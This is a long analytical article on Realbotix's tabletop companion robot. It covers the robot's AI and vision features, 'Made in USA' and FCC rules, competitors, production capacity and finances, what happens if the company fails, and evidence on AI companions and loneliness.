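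Changing the model can also change the character. Aria's instructions might describe her as warm and a little teasing, and two models will apply that description differently. One may give longer answers or refuse subjects that the other discusses. The models also have their own safety rules, and Kiguel told Mitchell that Realbotix mostly follows the practices of the companies whose AI it uses. Realbotix can reduce the differences by testing its four characters on each model, but it can't easily do that for every model an owner might run at home.

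### What Vinci sees

The robot's only input is sound unless it has Vinci, Realbotix's optional camera system. Realbotix announced Vinci when it delivered the first robot equipped with it to the telecoms company Ericsson. Vinci is meant to recognise people, interpret their emotional cues, recall earlier conversations with them, detect motion, and identify objects and colours. GeekWeek also lists spatial orientation as a feature for the new line.

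The software recognizes a person by converting the face in the camera image into a set of numbers and comparing it with the sets it has stored. When it finds a match, it can load its notes on that person. In a household of two, this would keep the robot from asking one partner about the other's dentist appointment.

A camera in the eye makes eye contact easier. If the owner's face drifts to the left of the picture, the controller turns the eyes left until the face is centered again. The robot then appears to look at the person, because its pupils point where the camera does. A robot without Vinci might still move its eyes in a preset pattern, but it could not reliably find the person in front of it.

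Vinci developed from a vision system that Realbotix launched in February 2025. The Robot Report's *Realbotix releases Robotic AI Vision System for its humanoids* (2025) lists face and object recognition, facial tracking and real-time scene detection among that system's features, so most of Vinci's abilities aren't new. Local processing may be new, since Biometric Update's *Realbotix says biometric AI vision system offers more sensitive robot companions* describes the earlier system as cloud-based, while GeekWeek reports that Vinci processes images locally. This would avoid sending a constant stream of video over the internet and could make the robot react faster. It would also require a reasonably powerful processor in or near the robot, which may help explain why Vinci is optional.

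Kiguel told Mitchell that the system can judge whether a person looks happy or sad and pass that to the AI so that it can react. He called it "actually a brain". Vision software could do this simply by labeling the expression and adding a line such as "the user looks sad" to the language model's text input. The model could then reply with sympathy or ask what is wrong.

Software may detect a scowl correctly and still be wrong in inferring anger, because expressions don't reliably match feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not reliably. Adults scowl roughly 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. How people show an emotion also varies with the culture and the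 situation.

Vinci's emotional cues are useful as hints, but it is risky to treat them as facts. A wrong guess does little harm if the robot asks, "You look a bit tired, how was your day?", but the owner will notice the mistake if it takes a grieving person's polite smile for happiness and replies cheerfully. The conversation itself gives the language model better evidence, because people often say how they feel. A well-designed system would give more weight to what people say than to their facial expressions. Realbotix has published no figures on how accurately Vinci reads emotions.

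### A hundred languages or one?

The robot can communicate in more than 100 languages, according to Safa, and GeekWeek reports that it is meant to answer in whichever language it hears. But Realbotix wrote on its product page, as archived in April 2026, that the AI supported conversations "exclusively in English" because Azure couldn't provide lip-sync in other languages.

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, Realbotix had announced that its robot spoke 15 major languages fluently and could reach more than 147 other languages and dialects through the cloud. The English-only answer on the April page may have been out of date, but someone had left it in place when editing the page after the announcement. Another answer on the page mentions ChatGPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

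The two statements can both be true if they refer to different parts of the system. A language model can write in dozens of languages, and speech software can pronounce many of them. But the face also needs mouth shapes timed to the sounds of each language, which Realbotix said were missing. Without them, the robot could speak Polish while its lips moved out of step, or while its jaw just opened and closed with the volume. That would be a noticeable flaw in an $11,950 robot whose main attraction is its face.

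Realbotix may have solved the problem since April, either through improvements to Azure or by changing suppliers. Its launch claim doesn't confirm this, since "communicate" could mean speech without matching lip movements. The quality of speech recognition and voices also varies by language, as does the delay. A family that wants the robot for a grandmother who speaks mainly Tagalog or Vietnamese should ask for a demonstration of a conversation in that language, with the sound on and the face visible.

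## What does "US-made" mean here, and what else could an American buy?

Realbotix manufactures its robots in Las Vegas with 85% American-made components, according to Koetsier. The company has also made a broader claim. It advertised its robots as "Manufactured in the USA" on its website in July 2025 and used almost the same phrase in its August 2026 results. US law treats the two claims differently.

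The 85% figure depends heavily on what Realbotix is counting. If a robot has 100 parts, of which 85 are made in the US at $10 each and 15 are imported motors and chips at $60 each, then 85% of its parts are American, but they make up only 49% of the total parts cost ($850 of $1,750). Motors, cameras and processors are among the more expensive parts of a talking robot, and many of the world's suppliers are in Asia, so a count of parts could considerably overstate the American share of the cost.

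### When can a seller claim "Made in USA"?

Companies don't have to state the US content of most products they sell in the United States. If they do, they must have evidence for the claim, and the FTC can take action if it is misleading. FTC staff guidance separates unqualified claims, which have no conditions attached, from qualified ones, and gives "Manufactured in USA" as an example of an unqualified claim.

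A seller can make an unqualified "US-made" claim only if the product is "all or virtually all" made in the United States. Final assembly and all significant processing must take place there, and the product must contain no more than a negligible amount of foreign content. The FTC sets no fixed percentage. It considers the US share of manufacturing cost, how many steps separate the foreign material from the finished product, and how much the foreign content matters to how the product works.

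In one of the staff's examples, a company also in Nevada builds watches mostly from US parts and labour but uses Swiss movements, the mechanisms that keep time. The movements account for little of the cost, but the watches are useless without them, so an unqualified US-made claim is probably deceptive. A robot's motors are similarly essential, since its face can't smile or blink without them. If the other 15% of Realbotix's components includes the motors or the main processor, an unqualified "Manufactured in the USA" would be hard to defend for the tabletop robot, though it would be easier if the foreign content were minor.

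The FTC applied this reasoning to electronics in a 2026 case, when it alleged that TouchTunes had falsely advertised electronic dartboards as made in the USA. TouchTunes did the final assembly in the United States, but the computer chips, cameras and flat screens came from abroad. The company agreed to a proposed order that included $625,000 in payments.

A qualified claim specifies how much of the product is American, or which part of the work happened in the US. The FTC's examples include "60% U.S. content" and "Made in USA of U.S. and imported parts". A statement that Realbotix builds its robots in Las Vegas with 85% American-made components is also a qualified claim, and is acceptable if it is accurate and the company has records to support it. The staff guidance also describes a lawn mower with 15 to 20% foreign content, which its maker can label "Assembled in USA". Realbotix's figure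 implies a similar foreign share.

SuperDroid Robots, another American humanoid maker, already words its claim this way. The specifications in its *Rocky Biped Humanoid Robot* give the origin as "Made in the USA; some imported components, including motors". A buyer learns more from that wording than from a percentage alone.

To support either claim, Realbotix would need to know where the contents of the parts it buys come from. A motor from an American supplier may contain imported magnets, wire and electronics, and the FTC's staff advises manufacturers to ask suppliers for the US share instead of assuming it is 100%. Companies must also revise their claims if their sourcing changes, which could easily happen here because Realbotix hasn't yet begun producing the tabletop robot in volume.

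The FTC doesn't approve origin claims in advance, so the lack of an objection isn't evidence that a claim is true. Since 2021 it has been able to seek civil penalties for false unqualified labels, including those in online shops. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Targets “Made in America” Claims*, the president has since ordered the agency to prioritize such cases, without changing the standard.

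### Which robots has the FCC restricted?

Realbotix also treats US manufacturing as protection from competitors. In its August results, it argued that new rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) "effectively prohibit the importation and sale" of competing Chinese robots. It concluded it was one of the few companies designing and building lifelike humanoids in the United States.

The FCC regulates equipment that emits radio-frequency energy, which includes nearly everything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A new model generally needs an FCC equipment authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell it in the US. For many products, the maker has a laboratory test a sample and then applies to a certification body. The applicant must also certify that the product isn't on the FCC's Covered List, a register of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk.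 Equipment on the list can't be authorised, so new models of it can't be sold in the US.

On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. The day before, a group of government agencies convened by the White House had told the FCC that such robots could be used to spy on Americans or be taken over remotely. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes a real case, a flaw discovered early in 2026 that gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots.

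The listing applies to a "mechanical mobile device" that meets several conditions, which the law firm Wiley lists in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026):

- It can travel, avoid obstacles, navigate or move on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator, following commands or its own sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds, including any docking station.
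- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

The definition lists humanoids and four-legged robots, but it also covers ordinary robot vacuums and lawn mowers that meet the conditions. It excludes drones, road vehicles, medical devices and certain stationary robots. Other rules already cover some of these exclusions.

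The FCC took its definition of "foreign-produced" from the Buy American rules for government purchasing, as Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains. A robot counts as domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. The maker's nationality doesn't matter, so an American company that builds its robots in China faces the same restriction as a Chinese one.

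Realbotix's 85% would clear both thresholds comfortably if it is a share of component cost, but the imaginary robot with 85 cheap American parts would fail, at 49%. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the Buy American rules waive the cost test for commercially available off-the-shelf products, so a robot may not have to pass it. A robot can therefore be domestic for the FCC and still contain too much foreign content for an unqualified "Made in USA" claim.

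### Does the rule keep Chinese rivals out?

Realbotix's reading is mostly right for new Chinese robots that walk or drive themselves around. Their makers can apply to the Department of War for a Conditional Approval, which exempts a particular robot or class of robots. Applicants must disclose their ownership and supply chain and present a plan for manufacturing in the United States. Applications close on 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers, regardless of its plans to manufacture in the United States.

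RoboStore had been the main North American distributor for Unitree, the Chinese maker of some of the most popular and affordable humanoids. By August it had responded to the US ban by planning to make its own robots on Long Island, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026).

But the rule lets Chinese robots already on sale stay on the market. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may keep importing and selling any model the FCC authorised before the listing, and owners may keep using the robots they have. Makers can also send those robots many software updates until at least January 2029. Hardware changes require a separate waiver, and Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC granted the first such waiver for a robot in October. Older models could therefore remain competitors for several years.

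Realbotix's reading is least convincing for robots like its own tabletop model. The definition begins with the word "mobile", and a stationary head and torso can't travel or navigate. A Chinese company that built an equivalent robot would therefore have a good case that the listing doesn't cover it, even if the robot had a camera and Wi-Fi and weighed well over 4.4 pounds. For the same reason, Realbotix probably doesn't need its 85% to sell the tabletop robot in the United States, although the robot will still need an ordinary equipment authorisation.

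Some doubt remains because the exclusion for stationary robots ends with the words "intended for industrial or medical use", and a companion robot is for neither. A strict regulator might conclude that a stationary humanoid for the home gets no exemption. The better reading is that it doesn't need one, because an exclusion matters only for a device that meets the main definition. Morrison Foerster also warns about robots that are nominally fixed but that people can move. That could describe a full-size humanoid on a base that somebody has to push, such as Realbotix's full-body version.

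The FCC has so far clarified the definition of a robot only for machines that travel. In August it left the definition unchanged but confirmed that automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses, may be covered even if they follow fixed paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

Some Covered List rules apply to Realbotix even if it makes its robots in the US. Since 13 October, the FCC has also refused to authorise certain products containing processing chips from companies named on the list, such as Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, wherever the finished product is made. Nothing suggests that Realbotix uses such chips, but it has to check the cameras and circuit boards it buys.

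### The closest rival, UBTech's U1

UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, launched the U1, a lifelike companion robot, on 30 June 2026 and sells it only to adults. The cheapest version, the U1 Lite, is an upper body with no legs. It costs 119,800 yuan, or about $17,000, according to *Why 10,000 buyers pre-ordered UBTech's new emotional AI robot* in the DROIDS! newsletter. The U1 Pro costs 169,800 yuan, about $24,000. The top model, the U1 Ultra, costs 880,000 yuan for the female version and 990,000 yuan, about $140,000, for the male one.

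The tabletop robot can compete with the U1 Lite on price without the FCC's rule, because it costs about $5,000 less even before a US buyer pays shipping and import duty on the Chinese robot. Realbotix's full-body version faces stronger price competition, because the U1 Pro costs about half the $49,950 that Koetsier reports for the Realbotix robot. Whether the FCC's rule protects the full-body version depends on how the U1 Pro moves. If the U1 Pro can cross a room by itself, the listing very probably blocks it, unless UBTech obtained an authorisation before 28 July or gets a Conditional Approval. If it stays where its owner leaves it, UBTech could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

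Reports of the U1's success vary and need careful reading. An early count recorded 3,000 deposits in eight days. The headline in DROIDS! gives 10,000 pre-orders, and Realbotix's August results cited a report that UBTech had sold more than 13,000 within ten days, mainly in Asia.

If the eight days and the ten days both began at launch, buyers must have placed 10,000 orders in the last two days. That is possible after a burst of publicity, but the counts more probably cover different periods, with 3,000 as the earlier figure and 13,000 as the later one. They may also measure different things, such as paid deposits and all reservations. Realbotix's results give the 13,000 figure third-hand, so it is best treated as a rough sign of demand.

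None of these figures is a count of robots in people's homes. UBTech planned to begin deliveries in mid-September, so the robots Realbotix described as "sold" in August were still on order. Realbotix also put worldwide humanoid sales in 2025 at about 13,000 and wrote that the market had nearly doubled in some segments, partly because of UBTech. The U1 orders would equal the 2025 total only if nearly all those buyers completed their purchases.

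Even so, thousands of deposits are good evidence that some people want a lifelike robot as a companion. They are weaker evidence of American demand for the tabletop robot, because the U1's buyers are mostly in Asia and many may have chosen a full body.

### What could a US household order instead?

An American who wants a robot in late 2026 has several options, most of which do something quite different from the tabletop robot.

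| Product | Price | Main purpose | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realbotix tabletop robot | $11,950 plus subscription | Company from a lifelike face | Reservations open, shipping due in the second half of 2027 |
| Realbotix B-Series bust | $15,000 | Similar, aimed more at events and hospitality | Special order, processed in 2 to 6 weeks |
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | Housework | Pre-orders since 2025, deliveries planned from 2026 |
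| Reachy Mini | from $399 | Learning and experimenting with AI | On sale |
| Companion app | Free or a monthly fee | Conversation | Immediate |

Realbotix's own older bust is the option most like the tabletop robot. In August, RobotShop listed the bust as a special order with a processing time of two to six weeks. It costs $3,050 more, but a buyer might receive it many months before the first tabletop robot ships. Most households that can wait will be better off with the cheaper tabletop robot.

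NEO is a human-sized robot from 1X that walks around the home and has arms for chores. RobotShop's *Is NEO Your Next Robot Companion?* describes it as one of the first humanoids designed for domestic life. It can fetch a glass or tidy a shelf, which the armless tabletop robot cannot do. When 1X opened pre-orders, it said its staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it hadn't yet learned, so early owners can't count on it to do all the housework alone.

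The tabletop robot's advantage over NEO is its face. NEO has a smooth head with cameras for eyes and no silicone skin or moving lips, so it can talk but can't smile at its owner. The tabletop robot also can't trip or fall on anyone, because it stays on a table.

Renting NEO for two years costs $11,976, which is $26 more than buying the tabletop robot before its subscription, and the renter doesn't keep the robot. Three years of rent comes to $17,964, about $5,300 more than owning the tabletop robot on its cheapest plan but $1,150 less than owning it on the most expensive one.

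The FCC's rule matters more for NEO than for the tabletop robot, since NEO is clearly mobile and weighs far more than 4.4 pounds. 1X can sell it in the United States if the model counts as domestic, received authorisation before 28 July or has a Conditional Approval. A buyer who has paid a deposit could ask 1X which of these applies.

Reachy Mini, the limbless desktop robot from Hugging Face, costs about a thirtieth as much as Realbotix's tabletop robot. It moves its head and two antennas, and owners can program it themselves. Its AI can run entirely on local hardware, without a subscription. But it looks like a small toy robot, and setting up a local language model takes some technical skill. Realbotix's robot offers a human face and a ready-made character to someone who doesn't want to write code.

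Buyers could also consider the Nori A3, which costs $1,688, about a seventh of the tabletop robot's price.

A companion app has no body, but the user can start within minutes, talk on a bus or in bed, and cancel after a month. The tabletop robot allows none of this, at least until Realbotix releases the digital counterparts it has promised for 2027. It does have a face that moves as it speaks and a fixed place in the room. Hesitant buyers can try the character first by talking to the digital Aria on Realbotix's website.

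## Can Realbotix build and deliver the robots on time?

Realbotix can probably ship some tabletop robots in the second half of 2027, since their heads closely resemble one it already makes. It looks unable to meet its larger target for the year. Even to deliver the first batch, the company of about 25 people must work several times faster than it was planning to last spring and find the money to keep operating until customers pay.

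### From 19 robots to 1,000

The first batch consists of 225 tabletop robots and 25 full-body ones. Four weeks after the launch, Koetsier reported in the introduction to his interview with Kiguel that Realbotix planned to produce 1,000 robots for delivery in 2027.

Both numbers could be right. In a launch post that RT en Español reproduced, Realbotix offered the robots "in limited quantities", so the 250 may be a first edition with more batches to follow. The 1,000 could also include older models such as the B-Series bust, or Kiguel may have raised his target after seeing the first reservations. But if shipping starts only in the second half of the year, any further batches have to ship within the same six months, which leaves little time to fix faults that the first owners find.

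Realbotix (2026) announced on 1 April that it planned to deliver 19 robots over March, April and May, or about six a month. This planned rate is the closest figure to a recent production rate. The table compares it with the rate needed to meet the 2027 targets.

| Target | Building period | Robots a month | Multiple of the spring 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 robots | March–May 2026 | 6.3 | 1 |
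| 250 robots | January–December 2027 | 21 | 3.3 |
| 250 robots | July–December 2027 | 42 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 robots | January–December 2027 | 83 | 13 |
| 1,000 robots | July–December 2027 | 167 | 26 |

If Realbotix started production in January, it could build the robots at a slower pace, but it would have to pay for parts and store finished robots for months before it could ship them.

The real rate last spring may have been lower than six a month. Realbotix reported only $184,000 in revenue for Realbotix LLC in the nine months to 30 June 2026, including fees for supporting events. Nineteen busts would have brought in $380,000 at the early 2026 starting price of $20,000, and $190,000 even at the April 2025 price of $10,000.

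Onconetix (2026), which has agreed to merge with Realbotix LLC, described the 19 robots as "previously ordered", so some customers may well have paid the old price. Realbotix may also have given discounts, lent some robots out or delivered some of them late. Kiguel said in the August results that revenue did not yet reflect the company's progress. Still, the plan for 19 robots is weak evidence that Realbotix can build six a month, let alone 42.

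Realbotix LLC's robotics, AI and engineering team grew from 8 people to more than 20 in a year, though many of them presumably write software or design parts. If ten people assembled robots full-time from July to December, each would have to finish about one a week to build 250 robots, or one roughly every 1.25 working days to build 1,000. That includes the wiring, the silicone face and the testing.

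Realbotix has also moved to new premises in Nevada, which Kiguel said have "the capacity to scale production". Getting enough motors may be harder than finding space. At one motor for each degree of freedom, the first batch needs about 4,800 motors, and 1,000 robots in the same proportions would need about 19,000. A late delivery of one type of motor could delay every robot that uses it.

The switch to a standard design should help a great deal, partly because it lets Realbotix order parts in bulk. The company has also made progress since CES in 2025, when it had only early prototypes. A year later it had three finished full-body models, heise online reported. So a first shipment in the second half of 2027 is plausible, although delivering all 250 by December would be a good result for a company this size. Visitors to CES in January could ask whether the robots on the stand came from the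 new production process or were built by hand for the show.

### What would a sold-out batch earn?

A sold-out first batch would cover only a few weeks of the group's operating expenses. In the quarter to 30 June 2026, Realbotix LLC had revenue of $132,000, and the group, including Intima, had $354,000. After the direct costs of making and supplying its products, the group had about $86,000 left (a gross margin of 24.4%) to put towards operating expenses of $1.82 million.

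The group's total loss was about $1.7 million for the quarter and $2.5 million for the full nine months. The nine-month loss would have been larger without one-off gains, including money from selling the Tokens.com web domain.

These are the latest accounts. Realbotix's financial year ends on 30 September, and small listed companies in Canada must file audited annual statements within 120 days, so the next set is due by late January 2027.

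At the launch prices, the first batch works out as follows.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 225 tabletop robots at $11,950 | $2,688,750 |
| 25 full-body robots at $59,950 | $1,498,750 |
| Total sales | $4,187,500 |
| Gross profit at a 24.4% margin | $1,021,750 |
| 250 reservation fees at $199 | $49,750 |

If the full-body version sells for the $49,950 that Koetsier reported, total sales fall to about $3.94 million and gross profit to about $0.96 million.

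A gross profit of $1.02 million would cover the group's operating expenses for about seven weeks at the June quarter's rate. Realbotix LLC usually accounts for 65% of those expenses, so the same money would cover the subsidiary alone for about eleven weeks. The reservation fees would cover the whole group's expenses for two and a half days, so they are useful to Realbotix mainly as a sign of demand.

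The 24.4% margin is at best a rough guide to the robots' profitability. It also covers Intima's products, and Realbotix attributed the drop from 37.1% a year earlier partly to the cost of expanding production and partly to a one-time accounting adjustment. Making one design repeatedly should cost less per robot, but Realbotix has also cut its price. If a $20,000 bust earned a 24.4% margin, it cost about $15,100 to make, and selling the same machine for $11,950 would lose about $3,200. Realbotix has to make the tabletop robot for much less than $15,100 to keep even a slim margin.

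These sums may help explain the target of 1,000 robots. In the same proportions as the first batch, 1,000 robots would bring in $16.75 million. At a gross margin of 24.4%, the gross profit would be $4.1 million, well short of the roughly $7.3 million in annual operating expenses at the June rate. At 43.5%, the group's margin for the nine months to June 2025, the gross profit would roughly cover those expenses. However, hiring more assemblers and staff would raise costs.

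A thousand owners would also pay between $240,000 and nearly $2.4 million a year in subscriptions, depending on their plan. Only part of that would be profit, because Realbotix has to pay for the computing behind the robots' conversations. The business could support itself with about a thousand robots, but not with 250.

### Who pays until the robots ship?

Until shipping starts, Realbotix depends mainly on money from investors, lenders and customers who pay in advance. If the June quarter is typical, the group's operating expenses will exceed its gross profit by about $6.9 million in the year to mid-2027. Building the first batch would cost another $3.2 million at the June quarter's gross margin. The cash needed is probably somewhat lower, since operating expenses often include non-cash items such as depreciation.

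Customers could provide a good part of the money. If Realbotix again takes half the price when a buyer confirms the order, a full batch would bring in about $2.1 million before the robots ship.

The parent has raised money by selling shares before. By December 2025, Realbotix had completed a C$7 million private placement, a sale of new securities to selected investors, at the equivalent of C$0.50 a unit. The shares closed at C$0.275 on 3 September 2026, which valued the company at about C$60.5 million, according to market data published with a release from Realbotix (2026). Raising another C$7 million at that price would take about 25 million new shares, increasing the total by about 12%. The company can probably still raise money this way, but existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the business.

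#### The Onconetix merger

The larger plan is a merger with Onconetix, a small biotechnology company that owns a blood test for prostate cancer. In what the two sides call a reverse takeover, Onconetix will formally buy Realbotix LLC with new Onconetix shares. Realbotix Corp. will receive enough shares to own 75 to 90% of Onconetix, and it will appoint four of the five directors. This will in practice give the robot business control of a company already listed on Nasdaq.

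The deal gives Realbotix LLC whatever cash Onconetix holds at closing and makes it easier to sell shares to American investors later. It brings no large cash payment for the robot business, because Onconetix is paying only in shares.

As of early December, Realbotix's merger has not closed. In May, the company expected to close by October 2026, and in August it expected to close in the fourth quarter. It has since extended the outside date, after which either side can usually end the deal, to 31 March 2027.

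The delay was fairly predictable, because a lot had to happen in the weeks before an October closing. On 3 September, Onconetix (2026) still wrote that it "intends to file" documents for the deal with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company has to register the new shares with the commission, which reviews the documents, and then put the deal to its shareholders.

Shareholders could also reject the merger. RTTNews reported that Onconetix's shares fell sharply when it announced the deal, and its existing investors would keep only 10 to 25% of the combined company. Onconetix has said the risks include failing to win shareholder approval and losing its Nasdaq listing. If Onconetix were delisted, Realbotix would lose its main reason for the merger.

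Onconetix is lending money to Realbotix LLC, which it wants to buy. Realbotix LLC signed a bridge loan (short-term borrowing meant to last until larger funding arrives) on 14 September. By the time the robots went on sale in late October, it had agreed to a further advance of $500,000, according to Realbotix. At the June quarter's rate, that would pay Realbotix LLC's share of operating expenses for between five and six weeks.

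The loan shows that Onconetix is committed enough to risk its own cash. It also suggests that Realbotix LLC couldn't comfortably wait for the merger. If the deal fails, Realbotix LLC will probably have a debt to repay and no new listing to help it raise the money, possibly in the same months it needs to buy parts.

A completed merger should make little difference to a customer's order. The customer's agreement would still be with Realbotix LLC, the same legal entity under a new owner.

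#### The January trading order

In January 2026, the Ontario Securities Commission imposed a management cease trade order on Realbotix because the company had missed the deadline for filing its audited accounts for the year to September 2025. Such an order stops senior executives from trading the company's shares, but other investors can still trade them. Regulators use it when they expect a late company to file soon. A full cease trade order, which stops everyone from trading, is much more serious.

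Realbotix planned to file its annual accounts on 6 March and its next quarterly accounts, also overdue by then, on 9 March. Kiguel said the company was in no other default and had not withheld any important information from investors. The regulator normally lifts the order once a company has made its overdue filings. Realbotix published its June results about two weeks before the deadline, so it seems to have dealt with the delay.

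The episode is a reason to be cautious about Realbotix's dates, because every listed company knows the deadline for its audited accounts a year ahead. It is not evidence of fraud. The next audited accounts are due just as the company expects to start processing tabletop orders, so they will be an early test of whether it meets its deadlines.

### How strong is the evidence of demand?

Realbotix's sales are the best evidence that people will buy its robots, but it has made few. *Your Child’s Next Teacher Could Be a Sex Robot* (Hawking, 2026) reports that a school district in Salamanca, in western New York, agreed to pay $57,590 for a robot called Sally. That was 39% below the list price of $95,000. One such sale equals 44% of Realbotix LLC's revenue for the June quarter, so a few customers can make a quarter look good or bad.

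The $4.19 million for the first batch assumes that everyone pays full price. If Realbotix had to discount the last robots by 39% to sell them, it would very likely lose money on each one.

Hawking asks why a school would spend tens of thousands of dollars on a robot when a laptop could run the same chatbot. Private buyers can ask the same question at $11,950. Some will decide that the face is worth it, and Realbotix needs only 225 of them for its first batch. The US has more than 130 million households, so that is about one in 600,000. This seems achievable, but finding several hundred more buyers by the end of 2027 would be harder because the most enthusiastic people would already have a robot.

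Realbotix has also announced a pilot with a European telecommunications company, which will test its robots as presenters and hosts in front of live audiences. The pilot may lead to orders, but trying out a robot on stage does not commit a company to buying more. It is also weak evidence of whether people want one at home. The number of reservations, and later of buyers who pay the balance, would be far better evidence.

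In its August results, Realbotix also relied on the report of 13,000 UBTech sales in ten days, but UBTech's own figure suggests a slower pace. At the launch on 30 June, UBTech's founder said the company had received more than 11,000 orders in the four weeks since pre-orders opened on 2 June, according to TechNode (2026).

#### A forecast that doesn't add up

In the same results, Realbotix cited a forecast that the world market for AI companions will grow from about $501 billion in 2026 to $972 billion in 2035, a compound growth rate of 36.6% a year. These numbers can't all be right. Growing from $501 billion to $972 billion means multiplying by 1.94 over nine years, and the yearly rate is the ninth root of that:

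(972 ÷ 501)^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 7.6%

At 36.6% a year, a $501 billion market would grow to about $8.3 trillion. To reach $972 billion at that rate, the market would have to be about $59 billion in 2026. Either the growth rate or at least one of the market sizes must be wrong.

The starting figure is also hard to believe, since $501 billion a year is about $60 for every person on Earth. The forecast comes from the market research firm Business Research Insights, and Realbotix repeated it without correcting the error. Realbotix also applied it to Intima's market, not Realbotix LLC's. A buyer can ignore the forecast when judging how many tabletop robots the company will sell.

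### What happens to the robot if the company closes?

Owners of earlier social robots have lost most of what they paid for when the maker ran out of money. In July 2014, the Boston company Jibo offered a small talking robot with a swivelling head, also called Jibo, on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo. Early backers paid about $499 and expected the robot around the end of 2015, but deliveries didn't begin until autumn 2017, when the retail price was $899. The company sold its assets the following year. In March 2019, the robots played a spoken farewell message telling owners that the servers needed for most of the robots' abilities would soon shut down. The Japanese company NTT later bought the technology and focused on hospitals and schools.

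Moxie is a closer comparison because its conversation also relied on large language models. Embodied, a company in Pasadena, California, made the robot for children aged about five to ten and sold it for $1,499 at first and $799 later. In December 2024, Embodied announced that an expected round of investment had fallen through and that it was closing. The robot needed the company's cloud servers to talk. Embodied told customers it could not offer general refunds, and it sent parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

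Some Moxies kept working because Embodied's staff, who were losing their jobs, prepared an update that let the robot connect to OpenMoxie, a free server program that owners could run on a home computer. Owners had to install the update before the company's servers shut down, then set up the program and pay for their own access to a language model. Many families would have struggled to do this.

People who have only reserved a robot can get their deposits back if the project's backer still has money. Mayfield Robotics, a start-up owned by the German engineering group Bosch, cancelled its home robot Kuri in 2018 and returned customers' pre-order deposits. Realbotix has no parent company like Bosch.

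If Realbotix closed after delivering the tabletop robots, much of their software could stop working. The table shows what would probably happen to each function, based on how the company's current and earlier robots work.

| Function | Likely outcome after a shutdown |
|---|---|
| Moving the face and neck | Possible, if the control software still runs |
| Talking through a Realbotix subscription | Stops |
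| Talking through the owner's own language model | Possible, if the controller app works without the company's servers |
| Matching the lips to speech | Stops if it still runs through the company's account with Microsoft's Azure |
| Remembering the owner | Notes stored at home remain, but the owner needs software that can read them |
| Recognising faces with Vinci | Possible, if all the processing is local |
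| Continuing the conversation on a phone | Probably stops |
| Repairs | Hard, once spare motors and faces run out |

The controller app is the most important item. Owners of Realbotix's earlier robots can connect their own language models, but they still need the app to operate the robot. If the app has to check for a paid subscription over the internet, a local language model won't keep the robot working when that check fails.

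Realbotix has the technology for a robot that can talk offline. At CES in January 2026, it demonstrated two humanoids holding an unscripted conversation using AI that ran "entirely on-device". It could also offer an offline mode on the tabletop robot, perhaps with a simpler language model and less accurate lip movements.

Before paying the balance, buyers would do well to ask for the offline mode and whether Realbotix will release the control software if it closes. The first batch is only 225 tabletop robots, so there may not be enough skilled owners to write a replacement. A promise to release the software later is worth less than an offline mode that works on delivery, because a company running out of money may have no engineers left to keep the promise.

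## Would a robot like this relieve loneliness?

Talking to the tabletop robot would probably make many owners feel less lonely for a while after each conversation. It is much more doubtful that they would be less lonely after six months. In the largest experiment so far, people who confided in AI every day became lonelier. But almost all this research involves chatbots on a screen, and it includes few of the people Kiguel most wants to help, who have hardly any human company.

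### The case for an artificial companion

Kiguel told Mitchell that he sees the AI, with or without a body, as an "assistive tool" for lonely people. He doesn't claim that a robot is as good as a friend. One of his examples was a widowed 75-year-old who lives alone and isn't going to start dating on Tinder. He also mentioned people who can't leave home, who live far from others, or who have social anxiety or post-traumatic stress, all of whom would get little help from advice to join a club.

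His argument is strongest for the hours when nobody else is available. Suppose someone's daughter phones on Sundays and a carer comes for 40 minutes a day. A robot that talks to them the rest of the week doesn't replace anyone, so the fair comparison is with watching television rather than seeing friends.

Kiguel also pointed to research linking social ties to long life, a link that is well established. Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues pooled 148 studies in *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (2010) and found 50% higher odds of survival among people with stronger relationships. This is evidence of how much loneliness matters, but the relationships were with other people, so it doesn't show whether a robot helps.

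No published study appears to have tested whether a Realbotix robot reduces loneliness. The company's recent customers include some seniors' residences, where a test would be fairly easy, but it has published no measurements from them. A useful test would ask residents how lonely they felt before and after several months with a robot, and compare their answers with those of similar residents without one. Until someone runs such a test, the best guide is research on other machines.

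### Relief after a short conversation

Texting with a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes can ease loneliness about as much as texting with a stranger. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) paid people online to spend 15 minutes texting with an AI companion, texting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the AI and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the other person. It didn't change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose about five points among those who did nothing.

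Both drops are small by the usual convention, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). The comparison with human company is also rough. The final analysis included only 54 people who knowingly talked to the AI and 46 who talked to a person. Those 46 were paired with strangers who were also doing paid online tasks, and an old friend might have helped far more.

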